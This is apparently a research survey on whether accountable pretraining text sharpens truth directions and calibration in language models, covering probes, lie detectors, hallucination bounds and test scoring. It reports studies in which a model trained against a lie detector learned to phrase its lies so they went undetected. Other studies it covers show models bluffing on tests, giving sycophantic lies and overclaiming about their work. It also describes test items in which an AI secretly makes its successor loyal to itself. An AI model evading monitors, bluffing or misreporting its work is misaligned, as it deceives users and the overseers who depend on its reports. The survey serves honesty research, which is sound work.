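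| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 (end) | 88% | 0.83 |

Memory and the truth signal grew together, perhaps because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism may be only one of several.

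### The argument from contrast

The entropy formula implies that the more successfully penalties keep falsehood out of a text, the less a model gains from learning to tell true statements from false ones. No experiment has tested this inference. If fraud made 0.2% of the statements in company filings false, as in the earlier example, the truth bit would be worth at most about 0.02 bits.

Adding cheap talk would restore the contrast. Suppose that 99% of accountable examples are true and 81% of the cheap talk is. An equal mixture is 90% true, which raises the benefit from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. But a model can often recognize a filing or a forum post by its style. Once it knows the source, the benefit falls to 0.39 bits, the average of 0.08 for accountable text and 0.70 for cheap talk. Nearly all of this comes from the cheap talk, where true and false claims appear in the same style. If every filing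 were true and every forum post false, the model could rely on style alone and would gain nothing by checking the facts.

A small benefit may still be enough for a truth direction to form. In the one-layer models, one formed even when 99.9% of the examples were true, though it took longer. The results for purely true text conflict. In the simplest model, which gave equal weight to all earlier tokens, the direction formed without any false examples, because memorizing the facts was enough to produce the cancellation. When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, it learned to ignore the first pair and no direction formed. Real language models also have trained attention, so the second result probably applies better to them. It suggests that some false text is necessary, though perhaps very little, given the result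 at 99.9%.

The web already contains plenty of false statements, and adding filings that make up 1% of the data would hardly change the mix. The argument from contrast is therefore mostly a reason to keep some of the text written without accountability. It also suggests a use for the known fraudulent filings in *BeanCounter*, which differ from honest filings in truth but not in style. These would help only where what the model has already learned bears on the claim. If a fraudulent revenue figure is the only one in the training data for that company, nothing will distinguish it from a true figure.

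### Truth, the majority or familiar wording

In the miniature world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. The experiments therefore can't distinguish truth from agreement with most of the training text, and the two differ when a misconception is popular.

Experiments that change what a model has learned suggest that the direction follows the training text. Slocum and colleagues applied truth probes to the models in which they had planted false claims, and the probes often classified these claims as true on multiple-choice questions. The probes made similar mistakes on the original model, though, so the question format may have been partly responsible. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The researchers fixed a truth direction in Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and translations, then fine-tuned copies of the model to accept different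 descriptions of the world. In all 12 cases they could test, negating claims from a copy's own world moved them toward "false", and negating claims from the worlds it rejected moved them toward "true".

So the truth direction seems to track what a model has learned to treat as true. Training on accountable text could correct the direction on a particular question by changing which answer the model learns, but a sharper direction would not by itself show that a claim the model learned as fact is a myth.

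Probes also separate true from false statements better when the wording is familiar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, translating them or rearranging the words to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUC of at least 0.96. The score fell steadily as the wording became less probable under the model, even with new probes trained on the altered text. The decline appeared in every model family tested, and also on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

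Models' knowledge of some subjects, such as marketing, held up better under rewording than their knowledge of others, such as history, and the amount of pretraining text on each subject did not explain the difference. Billions of tokens of filings might therefore teach a model many financial facts without making its knowledge of them robust to rewording.

Some supposed honesty directions depend almost entirely on wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a direction with a nearly perfect AUC on TruthfulQA questions, but the AUC fell to 0.52–0.59 on paraphrased questions.

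What a probe detects also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4–10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was close to 0, meaning the probes classified the negated statements backward. They were apparently detecting whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of negation. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. For arithmetic and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, a usable direction emerged only in later layers.

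### One direction or many

These differences have led some researchers to doubt that a general truth direction exists. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one set of trivia questions also worked on others, but mostly didn't work on other kinds of task. Most pairs of directions were more than 60 degrees apart. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some models have a consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one is closely related to how capable it is.

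Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and specialized truth directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and events in fiction. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others but failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so there was a general direction that the narrower probes had missed.

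Angles between directions can also be misleading. Activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in this model, so differences between two probes in the other dimensions hardly affect their outputs. When Ying and colleagues weighted dimensions by how much the activations varied, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one performed on the other's data, compared with 56% for unweighted similarity.

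A general direction may help detect falsehoods without helping the model avoid them. Ying and colleagues used these directions to steer a smaller Llama model while it answered factual questions. Most of the specialized directions slightly increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, but the general direction slightly reduced it. If training on accountable text strengthened only the general direction, the model's answers might not become more truthful.

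### How the direction shifts in later training

For simple statements, the truth direction survives later training. Du and colleagues trained probes on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and applied them to the finished version. These probes came within four percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the finished version itself. Steering carried over just as well. Any truth direction formed in pretraining would therefore probably remain in the assistant.

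Training can change how a model uses its truth direction. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open models before and after later training. Probes could classify negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several of the pretrained models didn't use this information in their answers. Later training largely fixed that. But when the task was to recognize whether a person or an AI had written a text, later training made the answers worse on average, even though the probes worked well. Adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the training data improved the answers for newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages.

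The change can also depend on the kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues' probes for other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the pretrained Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 in the finished assistant. Later training had moved the model's representation of sycophantic lying further from that of ordinary falsehood, which might help explain why assistants flatter their users more than pretrained models do.

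A model can also represent information about a speaker without this having much effect on whether it treats the speaker's claims as true. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examined models that checked claims posted by people with different jobs. Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage of training. In the pretrained model, the direction for the poster's status was partly aligned with the truth direction, favoring people with lower-status jobs. That alignment disappeared in the first stage of later training, and the model began to slightly disfavor those people instead. Both effects changed its probabilities by only about one percentage point. These results suggest that a model could represent a document as certified without this much affecting whether it treats the contents as true, and that later training could change the connection.

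### Why lie detectors fail

A lie detector for a language model is usually a probe applied to the model's own answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. It counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant.

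In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters, so a probe could do well just by recognizing the role. In the second, the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same character's instructions. The third tested whether the probe tracked truth or obedience. The researchers told the model to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and compared the probe's scores for a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The table gives the AUC of some of the probes for Llama 3.3 70B.

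| What the probe was trained on | Different roles | Same role | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
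| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The older probes had largely learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, because true answers usually do. To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. The probe tracked truth more reliably once its training examples separated the two, which is the argument from contrast applied to a probe instead of a model.

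Other confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests, but scored only 0.17 when both answers came from the same role.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises a related concern, that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. But it found that the direction separating falsehoods people believed in a given era from other falsehoods was nearly at right angles to the truth direction. Models can evidently represent what a certain kind of person would believe separately from what they treat as true. This is encouraging for the idea that a model can learn more than writing style from accountable text.

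### Evidence from pretraining

Like Ravfogel and colleagues' analysis of Pythia, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) followed truth directions through pretraining. It tested 360 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Amber. The accuracy of probes at separating true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions rose early in pretraining, then fluctuated. The researchers also took a steering direction from the version halfway through pretraining and applied it to the finished chat model. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction taken from the chat model itself. They derived both directions from other TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gain may come from a tendency to contradict the question, which the test often rewards.

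Both studies followed a single model trained on a single mixture of text, so neither compared accountable text with ordinary text. No published study seems to have made that comparison for truth directions. Ravfogel and colleagues' miniature world would be a practical place to start, since each of their models trained in half an hour or less. An experimenter could add a token to each example to identify its source, with 99% of one source's examples true and 81% of the other's. One model would train only on the more reliable source, and another on the same total number of examples drawn from both. If the argument from contrast is right, the second model should form a truth direction sooner. In another version, the less reliable source would always be false, and the experimenter could check whether the model learned more than how to tell the sources apart.

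## Whether calibration comes from pretraining text or from later training

Most people use assistants that have gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining. This later training rewards some ways of answering over others. On one view, those rewards determine how honest and calibrated a model is almost regardless of its pretraining text, even if accountable text strengthened the model's truth direction.

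A model can be calibrated in the probabilities it computes for possible answers, and also in the confidence it expresses in words, such as "probably" or "I'm 90% sure". Pretraining does a lot to calibrate the probabilities, but its effect on the wording is less clear.

### Why prediction calibrates probabilities

Suppose a model gives 90% to its preferred answer on a group of questions where the training text agrees with it only 70% of the time. Counting every other answer as one alternative, its average surprise is

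−0.7 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.1 = 1.10 bits

At 70% confidence, the surprise would be 0.88 bits. Training reduces surprise, so it pushes the model toward 70%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in general form in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model is overconfident or underconfident, on the whole, about the outputs to which it gives more than some threshold probability. Multiplying those probabilities by a common factor slightly below or above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1, would reduce the loss, so training could still improve the model. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so its conclusion is weaker than a low expected calibration error. But it fits well with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which the paper reprints. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement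 learning.

However, pretraining calibrates a model to its training text rather than to the facts, so a model can be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still repeat a popular falsehood. Text written under accountability could help by making the claims in the training data more accurate.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model must produce some plausible falsehoods (hallucinations), even if its training text contains none. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts.

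It builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday mentions in a text are for people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of the birthday mentions in further text of the same kind will be for people whose birthday wasn't in the first text. A model that has learned to follow "was born on" with a date will give one for these people too, and it will nearly always be wrong.

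Kalai and Nachum's later paper extends the result to questions that a model can answer with "I don't know". With N training examples, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share of examples whose fact appears once − 2 ÷ (number of possible wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − calibration gap

Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. If the share is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with no calibration gap gets at least 18% wrong.

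Company filings probably contain many such facts. A small company's headcount for a given year may appear in one annual report and nowhere else. A model trained on these filings would learn that annual reports state a headcount, and might well invent one for a company it had learned nothing about. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rare in their pretraining data.

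Text in which people admit ignorance would lower the limit, because an "I don't know" doesn't count as a fact that appears once. Witnesses often give such answers, but a witness who can't remember the color of a car is reporting a gap in their own memory. A model could learn from many such answers how often witnesses forget things, which has little to do with what the model hasn't learned.

These errors aren't inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. But it would predict ordinary text very badly, so models must mostly learn when to abstain in later training.

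### How tests teach models to bluff

Later training may do the reverse. Developers want high scores on prominent tests, and nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined gave "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. Those nine include all five general tests on which Wang and Levy compared their models.

Suppose a well-calibrated model has 90% confidence in its answers to 60 questions and 30% confidence in its answers to another 40. If it answers all 100, it will get, on average, 54 + 12 = 66 right and 34 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 low-confidence questions, it will average 54 right and 6 wrong.

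| Points lost for each wrong answer | Score if it always answers | Score if it abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 54 |
| 1 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | −36 | 36 |
| 9 | −240 | 0 |

Without a penalty, bluffing wins by 12 points. With a penalty of just one point, it loses by 16.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty in the instructions for each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

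p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) They want this rule in the mainstream tests, because a few specialized tests of hallucination can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

A human author is penalized for an error only if someone detects it. The executive in the earlier example would gain $1 million from a claim and would find the punishment for a false one as bad as losing $20 million. Suppose the law punished sincere mistakes too, and the executive isn't sure whether a figure is right. With a 10% chance that someone detects an error, publishing the figure is worthwhile only if the executive is more than 50% sure of it. With a 1% chance, it is worthwhile however doubtful the figure is. A test with an answer key catches nearly every error, so a penalty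 of a point or two is enough to change which answers are worth giving.

A legal penalty makes authors careful about what they know, but pretraining gives the model only the text they write. Later training can penalize the model's own mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues argue from the scoring rules and did not train models to test the effect, but other work supports them. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Xie and colleagues found that models trained to imitate examples tend to have calibrated confidence, while training that optimizes a reward makes models overconfident.

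Human raters may add to the problem. Many developers train a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score an assistant's answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which reward models gave plain statements higher scores than statements with added words of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. It also cites a finding that later training on human preferences worsened the calibration of models' computed probabilities but improved the calibration of the percentages they stated.

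### Whether hedged prose teaches calibrated wording

Accountable text can improve calibrated wording only if its hedges carry information about probability. Ulmer and colleagues report that people ordinarily use "possible" for anything from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame, and legal risk gives companies and witnesses another reason. Nobody seems to have checked how often events happen when companies say in filings that they "may" or "could", although a researcher could compare the risk factors in old filings with later reports.

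Models seem to pick up habits of hedging from text. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in news, scientific papers, Reddit comments and books, and found that their use differed between these kinds of text. "100%" was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who were absolutely certain. Expressions frequent in these texts also tended to be frequent in the answers of commercial models, with rank correlations of 0.33–0.53. But the researchers didn't know whether the models had trained on these texts, and none of the texts were filings or testimony.

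They also gave models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, including a suspect under interrogation, an employee trying to impress a boss, and a citizen addressing a monarch. A model playing the citizen almost always expressed uncertainty. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy varied drastically with the role, and calibration errors reached 44%. A model trained on depositions could similarly learn to hedge when a prompt sounds like a lawyer's question.

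A model that learned from perfectly calibrated hedges would still be miscalibrated in many cases, because the hedges express the author's uncertainty and not the model's. A scientist may have been right to write "probably" in 2010, but a model that has also trained on ten later confirmations should be more confident. An executive who certifies a headcount of 412 has good reason to be certain, but a model that saw the number once in training may not recall it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the general objection that models learn "how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

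A model might still use hedges consistently, but in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 out of 20 did, the confidence was 75%. For each hedging phrase, such as "it is likely", they averaged the confidence of all the sentences in which the model used it. This score measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are true.

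For GPT-5, the average confidence for a phrase predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with a typical error of 11 percentage points on the same set of questions and 26 points on a different set. So "it is likely" can express different levels of confidence in a medical answer and a history answer. Most models ranked their phrases similarly across question sets, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

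Later training can match the confidence a model expresses to its own knowledge. A developer asks the model each question many times, measures how often its answers agree, adds a phrase expressing that level of confidence to each answer, and trains the model on the results. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one such method, by Eikema and colleagues, that made models' hedges better calibrated. Human-written text can't supply these phrases, because the right one for each answer depends on what the particular model has learned.

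### Stated confidence in recent models

Studies from 2026 suggest that how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on research questions. When the model reported confidence of 90–100%, its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the same model's average confidence on that task was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most models from a month earlier were overconfident on the portraits, one of them by 29 percentage points.

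Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but newer models were sometimes worse. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident when judging whether texts contained hallucinations. One of them, GPT-6 Luna, was right less than half the time on one type, even when its confidence was as high as 95%. Calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model.

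How often a model is overconfident also depends on the form of its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it gave a number from a scale. Whatever a model learns about confidence from pretraining text, it evidently doesn't apply it evenly across tasks or ways of asking.

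### An effect of pretraining that survived

Pretraining can still have a lasting effect on behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories about AI systems affect how a model acts when told that it is an AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

The first of the four main versions used the ordinary text. For the second, the researchers replaced documents about AI and about sinister nonhuman characters, which made up about 9% of the web text, with other documents. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations in one version and behaving well in the other.

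The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In a typical question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers called the second kind of action misaligned. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them.

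All four models then got the same later training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Before later training | Before, textbook questions | After | After, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Little text about AI | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
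| Added stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Added stories of good AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Before later training, the rate was 36 percentage points lower for models trained on the stories of good AI than for models trained on ordinary text. Afterward the difference was 22 points, or 24 when the models were instructed to be honest, so 60–70% of the effect remained. Average scores on general benchmarks were 2–4 points lower for models trained on the stories.

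The model trained on stories of bad AI ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behavior early may have made that behavior easier for later training to target, much as some false text may help a model learn to distinguish truth. But when they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse than the ordinary one.

The timing results are also relevant to Levy's suggestion to use filings late in pretraining. When half a billion tokens of stories about good AI were added during the final billion tokens of training, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time. With about eleven times as many tokens of stories, added throughout training, it still did so 13% of the time.

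This is good evidence that a small amount of pretraining text can still matter after later training, but weak evidence about accountable text. The stories directly described what an AI does in situations like those on the test, while a company filing almost never describes an AI assistant answering questions. The researchers also tried classic fiction rewritten to include friendly AI characters, such as an AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. This text was less like the test and had far less effect, and filings are even less like the test. Some test questions concerned deception, but choosing the honest option from two is not the same as answering factual questions truthfully.

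The researchers trained each version only once and did not use reinforcement learning. More later training might have removed more of the effect, as one comparison in the paper suggests. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size whose developers didn't add these stories, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, about as low as the best result from adding the stories to ordinary text. OLMo 2 also had different pretraining text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training, but it shows that a developer can reach a similar score without adding the stories.

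### Training against a lie detector

Later training can also push the same model toward honesty or away from it, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) showed in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a dataset of 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and when the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

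They trained a probe on a small part of the data to detect lies, and used it to help label the rest. A lie that the probe missed was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a lie that it caught −1. If every lie had the same chance d of being caught, a lie would be worth

2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

on average, which is more than the truth only if d is below a third. An assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B did much worse than this suggests. With reinforcement learning, it lied in more than 85% of its answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the data. The model tried out many replies during training and learned to phrase its lies so that the detector missed them.

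In some runs, Cundy and Gleave let training move the model very far from its starting point. Its replies then all began with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest" and were vague. The model had learned this style from a reward, though it reads much like the writing of companies that fear lawsuits.

Training produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, or when the researchers kept the model close enough to its starting point. A method that learned from fixed pairs of replies, without trying out new ones, kept lies below 25% at realistic detection rates. All these models started from the same pretrained Llama model, so later training caused the differences between them.

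### Similar ability, different honesty

Finished models of similar ability also differ widely in how much they overclaim. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 real requests that scientists had sent to an AI service, often with data files attached. Three AI judges read each answer, opened the files the model had produced, and marked whether the answer claimed more than the model's work supported.

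The share of assessments that the judges marked for overclaiming ranged from 6.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Ability explains little of this variation. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had nearly the same overall score, 7.46 and 7.62 out of 10, but the judges marked Luna for overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments and Opus in 32.6%.

The size of that gap is uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges. It scored its own work generously and ranked Luna, from the same company, second of the nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. No human checked the scores. Brueckner and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to any particular training choice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic differ in both pretraining text and later training, and none publishes enough about either to separate their effects.
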